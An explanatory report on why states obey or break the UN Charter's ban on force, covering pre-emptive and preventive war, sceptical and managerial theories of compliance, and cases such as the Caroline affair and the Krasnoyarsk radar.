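# Why states obey, or break, the rules on the use of force: theories of compliance and legitimacy

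## The ban on force and what it means to obey it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization and that nearly every state has joined, forbids member states to threaten or use force against each other. No world police force enforces the rule, and the states best able to break it are the hardest to punish. Theories of compliance with international law try to explain why a state that could gain by attacking another would hold back because of such a rule. Governments have broken it many times, but far more often they have left weaker neighbours alone. Scholars disagree about how much of that peace the rule accounts for.

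Some scholars hold that states obey the ban on force only when it suits them. Others attribute compliance to the work of treaty bodies, the legitimacy of the ban, the gradual adoption of international rules into national law, or a government's concern for its reputation. Testing any of these explanations requires knowing what the ban forbids and what would count as obeying it.

### The rule and its two exceptions

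Article 2(4) bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the United Nations. The drafters avoided the word "war". The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had renounced war as a tool of national policy, but governments could sidestep it by fighting without declaring war.

One exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the right of other states to come to its aid. None of them needs permission first, but they must immediately report what they do to the Security Council. The right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

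The other exception is force that the Security Council authorizes. The Council must first find that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order measures short of force, such as a trade embargo. If it judges these inadequate, it can authorize military action, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. A decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it, even when the action would be aimed at that member.

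The drafters had planned for stronger enforcement. Under the Charter, members were to place armed forces at the Council's call, under the direction of a Military Staff Committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel on Threats* (Kirgis, 2004) describes that committee as moribund. The Council relies instead on states willing to fight. It cannot act at all against a great power, and any other state that tried to enforce the rule would have to go to war with that power.

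### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", which leaves open whether a state may strike first when it sees one coming. Pre-emptive force meets an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen, while preventive force is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability that may become dangerous later. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, a study for the US Army War College, Gray (2007) distinguishes the two by who has decided on war. Before a pre-emptive strike, the enemy has already decided, and the target can only strike first or wait to be attacked. In a preventive war, the attacker chooses to fight because it fears how the balance of power will shift if it waits. The more distant the danger, the more the attacker has to guess. Gray adds a looser category, precautionary war, in which the attacker only suspects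 that a threat might one day emerge.

The usual example of each comes from Israel's history. In June 1967 Israel struck Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai. Textbooks treat that strike as pre-emptive, although some scholars doubt that the conditions for a true pre-emptive war existed. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osiraq nuclear facility in Iraq. Israel feared the weapons that Iraq might later build there, but no Iraqi attack was imminent.

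The classic test for pre-emptive force comes from a dispute over a border raid. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, recounts how Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River on the night of 29 December 1837 and set fire to the Caroline, an American steamer that had carried arms and supplies to rebels against the Canadian government. Probably one American died. Britain and the United States quarrelled for years, at times coming close to war, until the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, and the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, agreed on the law while still disagreeing about the facts. Webster's formula requires a state that strikes in self-defence to show a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

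The raid was a poor example of the test named after it. Weeks earlier the rebels had occupied Canadian territory and begun shelling the mainland, so the militia were weakening an attack already in progress. In a review of Craig Forcese's history of the affair, Waxman admits to having described it wrongly. The test has authority because governments and lawyers have invoked it since, and Waxman thinks it can be read as a flexible standard as well as a bright line.

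How far the formula survives under the Charter is disputed. The fullest official answer came from the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change in *A More Secure World* (2004). The panel accepted that a threatened state may act first if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the response is proportionate. It refused to extend that right to preventive force by a state acting alone. The panel reasoned that a government with good arguments and evidence for preventive force should take them to the Security Council, and that if the Council says no, there is by definition still time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. It also feared the precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Kirgis reads this as a clear rejection of the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which said the United States would act against emerging threats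 before they were fully formed.

Gray takes the opposite view, that the Charter does not oblige a victim to wait for the first blow and preventive action is therefore "legal, or legal enough". Gray grants that this reading leaves no legal constraint on a state's right to resort to force. That is a serious drawback, since a self-defence exception that wide would leave the ban without effect. Gray's practical point is harder to answer. When weapons of mass destruction are involved, a state that waits until hostile behaviour confirms its suspicion may have waited too long. The panel's reply depends on deterrence and containment still working after the rival has its new capability, which may be true for some weapons but not others.

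Governments have a reason to call their use of force "pre-emptive" rather than "preventive", because "pre-emptive" is the more respectable label. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026 in an operation described as "pre-emptive". But *Iran war* (2026), an explainer from the German broadcaster DW, lists grounds they gave that included restricting Iran's ballistic missile programme and ending its support for terrorist groups. Those aims fit the definition of preventive force.

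### Four relations between a rule and conduct

A state may stay within these limits for very different reasons. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, by the American international lawyer Harold Koh (1999), offers a clear way to sort them. It describes four relations between a rule and conduct, using the English habit of driving on the left as an example.

The match may be coincidence, if a driver happens to keep left and would do so without a rule. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the behavior of millions of drivers. In conformity, drivers know the rule and follow it when it is convenient, but don't feel bound by it; Koh imagines a few Scots who swerve to the right on empty roads in the Hebrides. Compliance, in Koh's sense, means accepting the rule for external reasons, such as avoiding a ticket or a collision. Obedience means that people have made the rule part of their own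 values and follow it even when no one is watching. A driver doing 100 miles an hour who brakes to 60 at the sight of a police car complies with the speed limit but does not obey it.

Suppose a state with a strong army has long claimed a valley held by a weak neighbour, but has not invaded in fifty years. Any of the four relations could explain why.

| Relation | Why the state stays out of the valley | What might send it in |
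|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | It has no use for the valley, and the ban plays no part in its thinking | Someone finds oil there |
| Conformity | Its leaders know the ban and keep to it because doing so costs them nothing | Keeping to the ban becomes inconvenient |
| Compliance | Its leaders want the valley but expect sanctions or a hostile coalition | The states that would punish it are distracted or divided |
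| Obedience | Ministers do not regard invasion as an option, and officers and lawyers would object if someone proposed it | A danger so grave that the leaders set the rule aside or reinterpret it |

For fifty years, an observer at the border would see the same thing in every row. What the observer sees would differ between rows only when circumstances change, so a long peace is weak evidence about what caused it.

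Koh uses the word compliance narrowly. Much research uses it for any behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason, and this report does the same from here on. The effect of law is the difference between what a state does under a rule and what it would have done without it. A state that stays out of the valley by coincidence is therefore complying, even though the law has no effect on it.

Restraint out of fear is harder to classify. If the neighbour's allies would have fought for the valley with or without the Charter, the restraint is due to their armies, but if they would mobilize partly because an invasion breaks a rule they value, it is partly due to the rule. Koh illustrates the sceptic's view with Iraq, which came to respect Kuwait's borders because other nations drove Saddam Hussein's army out. But those nations fought with Security Council authorization to reverse an invasion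 that the Charter forbade, so even this example does not cleanly separate the effect of power from that of law.

Obedience is hard to attribute to a state, because a state has no conscience. The word has to refer to the people who decide and to the laws and routines they work within. Koh argues that the most effective law enforcement is internal obedience, since traffic, litter and tax laws depend mainly on people who follow them unprompted. A great power considering war has no police to stop it, so obedience is the only relation in the table that could restrain it without an outside threat.

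### Why a high average says little about war

The best-known claim about compliance comes from Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly every state probably respects nearly all of international law, and keeps its obligations "almost all of the time". This is plausible as a description of international law in general, but it is weak evidence about compliance with the ban on force.

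Most of the obligations in Henkin's average concern matters such as mail, air traffic, trade and the treatment of diplomats, where states seldom gain much by cheating. Bradford, in *International Legal Compliance*, an annotated bibliography of the field, notes that some scholars find that cooperation is far easier to sustain in this "low politics" than in the "high politics" of war and peace. Bradford also records a more general doubt, that states may often comply with an agreement only because it requires little beyond what they would have done anyway.

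The same doubt applies to peace between states. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, built a data set with one entry for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of its 303,814 entries, 1,042 (0.34 per cent) recorded a pair at war. Someone who predicted peace for every pair in every year would have been right more than 99.6 per cent of the time, but would have missed every war. Most of the pairs had no realistic chance of fighting. King and Zeng give the example of Burkina Faso, a landlocked country in West Africa, and St. Lucia, an island in the Caribbean. Article 2(4) does not explain why those two are at peace. A low count of wars also doesn't show that violations are rare, because much force falls short of war. The United Nations panel wrote that members used military force "literally hundreds of times" in the organization's first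 44 years, and that Article 51 only rarely gave them a credible justification.

A better measure would exclude coincidental compliance by counting only the occasions on which a government had both the means and a motive to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of the entries were of that kind and included all the wars. States would then have held back in about 65 per cent of those cases, rather than 99.66. The real number of such occasions is unknown and hard to establish. If a rule works so well that ministers never discuss an invasion, there is no evidence that they were tempted, and the case is left out of the count. The measure would therefore miss some of the obedience it was meant to capture.

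King and Zeng conclude that wars carry far more statistical information than years of peace, and they advise researchers to collect every war but only a small sample of the years of peace. The most informative cases for studying the effect of law, which are even rarer than wars, are decisions in which a government had reason to attack, seriously considered it and left a record of why it did or did not.

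States may face a decision of that kind over artificial intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let that state impose its will on every rival. A government that believed a rival was close to building superintelligence would have a strong motive to use preventive force and, if it was right, might not get a later chance to act. The theories, and the historical cases that test them, lead finally to the question of what could still restrain such a government.

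## Whether states obey only when it suits them

Sceptics hold that states comply with the ban on force only when they would have held back anyway or when someone stronger makes them. The best-known version of this view is *The Limits of International Law* (2005), by two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner. They argue that international law emerges from states pursuing their own interests, in light of how they see other states' interests and power. On this view, a government may cite Article 2(4) when it refrains from using force, but the article is not the reason it refrains. *Coercive Enforcement of International Law* (2012) observes that sceptics of international law press this point hardest on the use of force. To show that the ban has an effect, one has to find cases of restraint that Goldsmith and Posner's theory cannot explain.

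### Four patterns of behaviour

Goldsmith and Posner sort the behaviour that lawyers call compliance into four patterns. The simplest is coincidence of interest, which matches the first of Koh's relations. Norway and Sweden, for instance, each gain more from an open border than from conquering the other. In coordination, each state wants to fit its conduct to the other's and cares little about the details. Two navies that patrol the same strait need a line between them to avoid shooting at each other by accident, and almost any line will do if both know where it is.

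Cooperation is harder to sustain, because each side is tempted to cheat. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Either might gain from a surprise raid, but both would be worse off if both struck, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the two states met only once, each would do better to attack. Because they expect to face each other for decades, each has reason to hold back as long as the other does. The last pattern is coercion, in which a stronger state or coalition forces a weaker one to give way, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

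Goldsmith and Posner first set out this scheme for customary law, the rules that states follow as a general practice and from a sense of legal obligation. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they tested it on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction. They concluded that most supposed rules reflected coincidence of interest, and that coercion or repeated dealings between pairs of states explained the rest. They doubt that large groups of states can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since watching everyone takes a lot of effort and members may disagree about what counts as cheating. The ban on force would then amount to many separate stand-offs between pairs of states. The American law professor Robert Hockett answers, in *The Limits of Their World* (2006), that these difficulties might limit how many states can cooperate without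 limiting the number to two.

Hockett also points out that coordination explains traffic rules better than it explains the division of scarce goods. The line in the strait keeps the peace only while neither navy wants the water on the other side, so coordination explains little about the cases in which states are tempted to go to war.

Goldsmith and Posner's theory predicts that a rule will fail when the balance of power between states shifts. If two states have settled on a division of territory and a shock, such as a new weapon or an economic boom, makes one of them stronger, that state will demand more, and a new division will replace the old one. In 2021, Goldsmith and Posner wrote that their book had held up well. Their examples included Russia's invasion of Georgia, its annexation of Crimea, and American readings of self-defence so broad that the exception had displaced the rule.

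Those cases fit the prediction that powerful states will break rules that no longer serve them. They do not show that the ban has never restrained a state, because a rule with a weak effect would also fail often when the stakes were high. Goldsmith and Posner deny that they ever called international law irrelevant. They accept that treaties and customs help states coordinate and cooperate, but they reject the assumption that legal obligation leads states to act against their interests.

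### Interest as an assumption

Sceptics argue that the ban on force does not itself influence what states do. They reason that states act to further their interests, and that when a state keeps to the ban, its restraint fits those interests.

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, shares the premise that states pursue their interests. But in *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman (2006) objects that Goldsmith and Posner assume this premise and then present it as a finding. Early in the book they decline to count a wish to obey international law among a state's interests. Some two hundred pages later they conclude that self-interest explains compliance better than habit, internalization or moral pull, but a model that leaves out respect for law cannot be used to show that states lack it.

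Goldsmith and Posner can reasonably defend their method on the ground that saying states comply because they like complying explains nothing and doesn't help predict when they will stop. They also left open, as a question for research, whether leaders have such a preference. If self-interest alone explained everything states do, there would be no need to add respect for law. The argument therefore depends on the premise that restraint fits states' interests, which has to be checked against history.

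Hockett doubts that anyone can test Goldsmith and Posner's claim that states obey only when it suits them, because their book never defines "interest" and "power" independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. An invasion could be explained by saying that the state wanted land, and the lack of one by saying that it preferred peace. Since the claim fits both outcomes, neither could prove it wrong, so it doesn't explain why the state acted as it did. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to specify what a state wants before looking at what the state did.

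### What the case studies support

One of Goldsmith and Posner's cases nearly meets that standard. Under the rule of "free ships, free goods", a warring state may not seize its enemy's ordinary cargo from a neutral ship. According to Hockett's summary, the United States championed the rule through seventy years in which it fought no major war, then bent it during the Civil War. This was predictable from American interests, since a state wants to trade when it is neutral and to cut off its enemy's supplies when it is at war. In the Boer War, Britain followed the rule at first, stretched it for a few months, and returned to it when the United States and Germany threatened to retaliate.

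The sceptical reading does not answer Hockett's question of why these governments stretched the rule when they could have ignored it. A strained legal argument is worth making only if openly breaking the rule would do the government more harm. The pressure on Britain is also ambiguous, since Goldsmith and Posner would call it coercion, while international lawyers would call it informal enforcement of the rule.

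David Golove, a law professor whose work Guzman summarizes, makes a more damaging criticism. He complains that Goldsmith and Posner infer motives from events and make little effort to find out what the decision-makers thought, although the archives hold a great deal of evidence. In his reading, customary law played a "surprisingly robust role" in the disputes between Britain and the United States over neutral rights. Guzman notes that a handful of cases could never prove that custom has no independent influence on states, but a single counterexample could refute that claim. If Golove is right, the neutral-rights case, which Goldsmith and Posner themselves use, is such a counterexample. But that case concerns the seizure of cargo, and a government that respects a rule about cargo may still disregard one about going to war.

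Guzman asks why the United States worked so hard to win Security Council support for its invasion of Iraq in 2003. Goldsmith and Posner's general answer to such puzzles is that legal talk demands little of a state, and every government engages in it because silence would make it look unreliable. Guzman replies that a state has no reason to fear looking unreliable about custom or multilateral treaties if nobody rewards it for keeping to them, and that legal campaigns take up money and senior officials' time. That is a good reply, but the Iraq case shows only that the American government placed some value on legal approval, since it invaded without it.

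### How a rule can change a selfish calculation

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. In *The Customary International Law Game*, Norman and Trachtman (2005) call the contrast between self-interest and law a "false dichotomy". A rule can change the consequences of an act, and a selfish state cares about consequences. Guzman makes the same point about reputation, arguing that a state that breaks the rules finds it harder to make agreements later.

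Suppose a government values a conquest at 100 and expects losses of 95 from the fighting. It stands to gain 5, so it attacks. If breaking the ban on force would add another 10 in losses through lost trust and hostile reactions, attacking would leave it 5 worse off, so it holds back. The law has then prevented a war even though the government has no respect for law. If the government expected to lose only 40 in the fighting, it would still gain 50 after the same penalty, so it would attack despite the ban.

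The ban would have no effect at all only if no decision were ever close enough for a small penalty to change it. Guzman regards that as an extreme assumption, but admits that there is no strong evidence either way on how much customary law affects behaviour. Norman and Trachtman concede that law has little effect where interests wholly coincide or coercion is complete, but they doubt that real cases are so pure. Their argument is most persuasive for a government undecided about a war of moderate value. It is much less persuasive when leaders expect an enormous gain or fear an enormous loss, because the penalty would also have to be enormous to deter them.

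Some states also have a selfish interest in the rule itself. Chatham House's *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026) argues that countries other than the superpowers treat adherence to international law as the foundation of stable relations. A small state that upholds the ban on force because the ban protects it is acting from self-interest, but that interest includes preserving the ban.

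Hockett adds that rules may shape interests over time. Goldsmith and Posner compare successive stable arrangements but do not model the change between them, so they can miss how a rule that states made for selfish reasons later influenced what their citizens were willing to do. Hockett's example is that the United States has not seized the oil reserves of Canada or Mexico. Respect for borders among American officials and the public may explain this better than a lack of interest in oil. A sceptic could answer that buying the oil is cheaper than fighting for it. The absence of an invasion is consistent with both explanations.

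### Why restraint is weak evidence

As with the disputed valley, fear, expense or lack of motive could each explain peace between states generally just as well as the ban on force does. There is also no good comparison group, because the ban binds almost every state. The UN Charter and the first atomic bombs both date from 1945, so either could explain any change in states' behaviour since then.

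An ordinary year of peace is only weak evidence that the ban on the use of force has an effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the ban has some effect and that it has none. For a typical pair of neighbours, the chance of a peaceful year is 98 per cent if the ban has an effect and 95 per cent if it has none, so one peaceful year should raise the observer's confidence that the ban has an effect from 50 to about 51 per cent. For a government that wants to attack and has the means, the chance that it holds back is 60 per cent if the ban has an effect and 30 per cent if it has none. If it holds back, the observer's confidence should rise from 50 to 67 per cent. It would take more than twenty peaceful years between the typical neighbours to raise it as much, even if each year counted as separate evidence.

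A government tempted to attack may hold back for several reasons at once, and its leaders' public statements are a poor guide to which reason mattered. In January 2026, days after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Donald Trump told The New York Times "I don't need international law". He added in the same interview that he did need to abide by it, JusticeInfo.net reported in *Trump says 'my own morality' is only restraint on global power* (2026). Neither remark shows how much the UN Charter influenced his decision to order the operation.

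Internal documents are more informative. According to the legal website Just Security, the administration's legal memo on the Venezuela operation treated the Charter as not binding on the president, at least in that context. Goldsmith had discussed such reasoning in *On the Legality of the Venezuela Invasion* (2026), which describes a Justice Department opinion that Article 2(4) does not, as a matter of US law, prevent the president from authorizing abductions abroad. Goldsmith concluded that the operation "pretty clearly" broke the Charter but that government lawyers would not find it terribly hard to defend (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The memo is good evidence that the ban on force carried little weight in the government's legal advice, but weaker evidence of the president's own reasons, since leaders may decide first and consult lawyers afterwards.

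Private records can also overstate the law's influence. An official who opposes a war for other reasons may use the law as a convenient argument, and a minute-taker may be writing with historians in mind. Records of practical obstacles can hide the law's influence. If allies refuse to lend their airbases because an attack would be illegal, a planner may note only that the attack has become too difficult.

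### What would show an effect of law

A strong case that the ban restrained a government would combine three kinds of evidence:

- **The state gave up a feasible and advantageous attack.** Its leaders believed at the time that the attack would probably succeed and that, apart from the rule, the gains would outweigh the costs. An attack that only looks attractive in hindsight does not count.
- **Decision-makers gave the rule as a reason in private.** Minutes, memoranda or diaries from before the decision show them treating the ban, or the reactions that breaking it would provoke, as a reason to hold back. The evidence is stronger if the person raising the point otherwise favoured the attack.
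- **Rival explanations fall short.** Fear of retaliation, military cost and lack of motive would not have been enough to stop the attack without the rule. Where a cost did matter, it arose at least partly because the attack would have been illegal.

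## The managerial model: violations as problems to be solved

*On Compliance* (1993), by the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states usually mean to keep their agreements, and that most treaty violations are not the calculated choices that sceptics take them to be. States usually fall short because the text is unclear, they lack the means to do what they promised, or the change takes time. Punishment does little about any of these problems, so the other parties would do better to find out what has gone wrong and help to fix it. Scholars call this the managerial model, and Chayes and Chayes developed it at book length in *The New Sovereignty* (1995).

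### Why states would tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply. They doubt that anyone could show this, and ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its record of leaving Turkey and Jordan alone. The opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes chose their assumption because it is more useful to people trying to improve treaties, and they give three reasons for finding it plausible.

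One reason states comply is economy of effort. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each treaty is still worth following, so they follow the rule unless something important has changed. An official who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Another reason is interest, since states need not sign treaties that do not suit them and often negotiate for years to get terms that do. The last is a sense of obligation. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments would hardly take such trouble over a treaty's wording if they expected everyone to ignore it. A sceptic could reply that states that only want to coordinate their conduct also need a precise text.

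### Three causes of violation and their remedies

Ambiguity is the first cause. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes leave a disagreement unresolved by choosing words that each side can interpret differently. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles, led to many disputes over ambiguous terms. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most American complaints about Soviet conduct in the treaty's first fifteen years concerned grey areas. The two governments dealt with these complaints by negotiating agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode".

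Some governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Time lags can also look like violations. The START treaty gave Washington and Moscow seven years to cut their nuclear arsenals, so a count of missiles in the second year would have revealed little about whether either meant to comply.

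Chayes and Chayes compare these causes to defences in court: if the other parties accept the excuse, no violation has occurred. They do not expect perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the parties to a treaty likewise try to keep violations at a level they can accept.

The managerial model's remedies address the causes of violations. Siddiqui's *Compliance with International Law* lists the methods in *The New Sovereignty*, including reporting, monitoring, on-site inspection and regular review of each state's performance. When reports or inspections reveal a suspicious act, the state responsible has to explain it. If the text is unclear, the parties clarify it, and if the state lacks money or expertise, they supply some. Each step removes an excuse, until a state that is still in violation must either conform or defy the rule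 openly. Chayes and Chayes call this process "jawboning" and think that even a powerful state finds open defiance uncomfortable. *The New Sovereignty* dismisses sanctions as an expensive "waste of time", in Bradford's summary, although the 1993 article leaves room for coercion in egregious cases.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The authors illustrate jawboning with a dispute over a Soviet radar. Large radars can guide interceptors as well as warn of an attack, and they take years to complete, so they would have been the slowest part of a forbidden missile defence to build. The ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing north-east across Soviet territory.

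The American representative raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such questions, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but this was a cover story. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. By their account, the military needed early warning of missiles from the north-east, but a lawful site in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk mainly because it was cheaper.

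The excuse became less credible as prominent American supporters of arms control also rejected it. In 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, tried to bargain. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an offer to turn the site into an international space centre, and another to dismantle the radar if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. The United States wanted the radar removed, and its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) ruled out any new treaty on strategic arms while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which could have entitled the United States to suspend the ABM Treaty.

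American officials also worked out what a settlement would require. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to the US Secretary of State, Nitze and Timbie proposed that the two antennas and the buildings that held them be removed, while the power supply might stay. Experts from both sides would settle the details.

Construction stopped in October 1988. A year later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun by the end of May 1990.

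Much of this fits the managerial model. The two sides argued for six years, the Soviet excuse collapsed, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the violation was deliberate, and none of the model's three causes explains it. The United States also withheld a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, which the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, badly wanted. Persuasion established that the radar was illegal, and the prospect of the new treaty gave Moscow a reason to act on that finding.

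Exposure alone did not resolve a later dispute. Russia deployed cruise missiles that the United States said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to Arms Control Wonk, neither the Obama nor the Trump administration believed the Russian explanation. Russia kept the missiles, and in 2019 both countries abandoned the treaty.

### The objection from depth

The most influential criticism of the model concerns the evidence for it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high and that states seldom punish violations, but they deny that this shows punishment is unnecessary. States choose what they sign, and they may avoid treaties that would need enforcement. They illustrate the problem with a school district that cuts its music budget, so that its orchestras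 rehearse far less. A board member hears about as few wrong notes at their concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Musical difficulty corresponds to the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To see why depth matters, suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each and are considering two treaties, one that cuts each force by 5 and one that cuts it by 50. A state that cheats keeps all 100 for a year before its rival finds out and suspends the treaty.

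| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles each side gives up | 5 | 50 |
| Yearly benefit to each side if both comply | 10 | 100 |
| Extra gain from one year of cheating | 5 | 500 |
| Years of suspension needed to make cheating a loss | 1 | 6 |

The deep treaty is worth ten times as much to each side as the shallow one (100 a year instead of 10), but a state gains a hundred times as much by cheating on it (500 instead of 5). The gain is larger because a state with 100 missiles has twice the force of a rival with 50, but little advantage over a rival with 95. Under the shallow treaty, a cheater would lose more from a one-year suspension than it gained. Under the deep treaty, a five-year suspension would only cancel the gain, so the threatened suspension has to last six years to deter cheating.

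Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts require the threat of a longer suspension. Because states value future benefits less than present ones, even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

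The history of arms control partly supports them. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at the existing level, and its successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so neither was hard to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members cheated on it. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which confusion about the terms could not explain.

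Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a broader test that scored fifty environmental agreements for depth and for the strength of their enforcement provisions. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, though Downs admits the measure of depth was crude. The result shows that states attach penalties to demanding treaties, which is good evidence that governments believe penalties work but weaker evidence that they do.

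### What the managerial school can answer

The managerial school replies that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect, so advice to rely on them may be ignored. Chayes and Chayes also argue that shallow treaties can grow deeper. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with little more than a promise to cooperate on research. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

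Downs and colleagues respond that most of the cuts came before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and that producers were ready to make them anyway. Downs also compared fourteen environmental agreements that started soft and inclusive with seven that started with fewer members and stronger enforcement. The typical soft agreement achieved significantly less, and nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to have achieved nothing. But the sample is small, and the founders of the strict agreements were probably keener from the start.

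The critics have trouble explaining some deep treaties. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, yet neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that there is no easy answer, but suggest that these treaties look deep only by comparison with the behaviour of a Soviet system that had disappeared by the time they wrote. This explanation is more convincing for START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years before.

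Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains widely ignored the limits because no one could watch them. In 1978 governments required separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes argue that a better-designed rule solved the problem. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a penalty deters only if someone can detect the offence.

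By 1998 the disagreement had narrowed to how to sustain deep agreements. Downs granted that most agreements need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to handle their difficulties.

### How far the model fits war

The depth of the UN Charter's ban on force, meaning how much it requires a state to change its behaviour, varies with the state and the occasion. It requires almost nothing of Burkina Faso and St. Lucia in their dealings with each other, since neither would attack the other anyway, but a great deal of a government that wants its neighbour's territory and could take it. Bureaucratic routine may well explain why officials in most capitals never think of invading anyone. It explains much less about a crisis, when leaders do reconsider whether to comply.

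Chayes and Chayes designed their theory for regulatory treaties, which manage a problem such as pollution or trade over many years. They acknowledge that incapacity is no excuse for breaking a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because any state can refrain from testing. Any state can also refrain from invading another, without a transition period. The closest case to a capacity problem arises when a government cannot stop armed groups from raiding a neighbour. Help with policing the border might prevent a war, but the neighbour would still be acting deliberately if it sent in its army.

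War also leaves less room for patience. The United States could argue about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years because the radar did not upset the basic bargain and could be dismantled. An invading army may overrun a country before any commission meets. The Charter contains one managerial device, the duty under Article 51 to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. This duty obliges a government to give reasons that others can examine, but only after the fighting has begun.

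Ambiguity is the one cause of violation in the managerial model that also applies to the rules on force, because states disagree about what counts as an armed attack. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, State Department lawyers argued that deploying them was not an armed attack and that force would be lawful only with the approval of the Organization of American States, the regional body. President Kennedy obtained its approval and began with a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, rather than an air strike. Chayes and Chayes say it would be foolish to claim that the law determined this choice, but they believe the need for approval contributed to it.

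Abram Chayes was the State Department's chief lawyer during the Cuban missile crisis, so he was well placed to describe what happened but also had a stake in how it was seen. The lawyers did give their advice before the decision. But an air strike also risked nuclear war, and fear of that might have been enough to rule it out. Many international lawyers thought that even the quarantine broke the UN Charter.

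Ambiguity can also serve a government that has already decided to attack. Downs suspects that states often cite unclear terms as cover for violations, and that negotiators sometimes leave terms vague on purpose. A government that calls a preventive strike "pre-emptive" exploits the same kind of ambiguity, and no court can compel it to defend that interpretation. A clearer rule would leave fewer excuses, but whether it would also make states more willing to obey is a question for theories of legitimacy.

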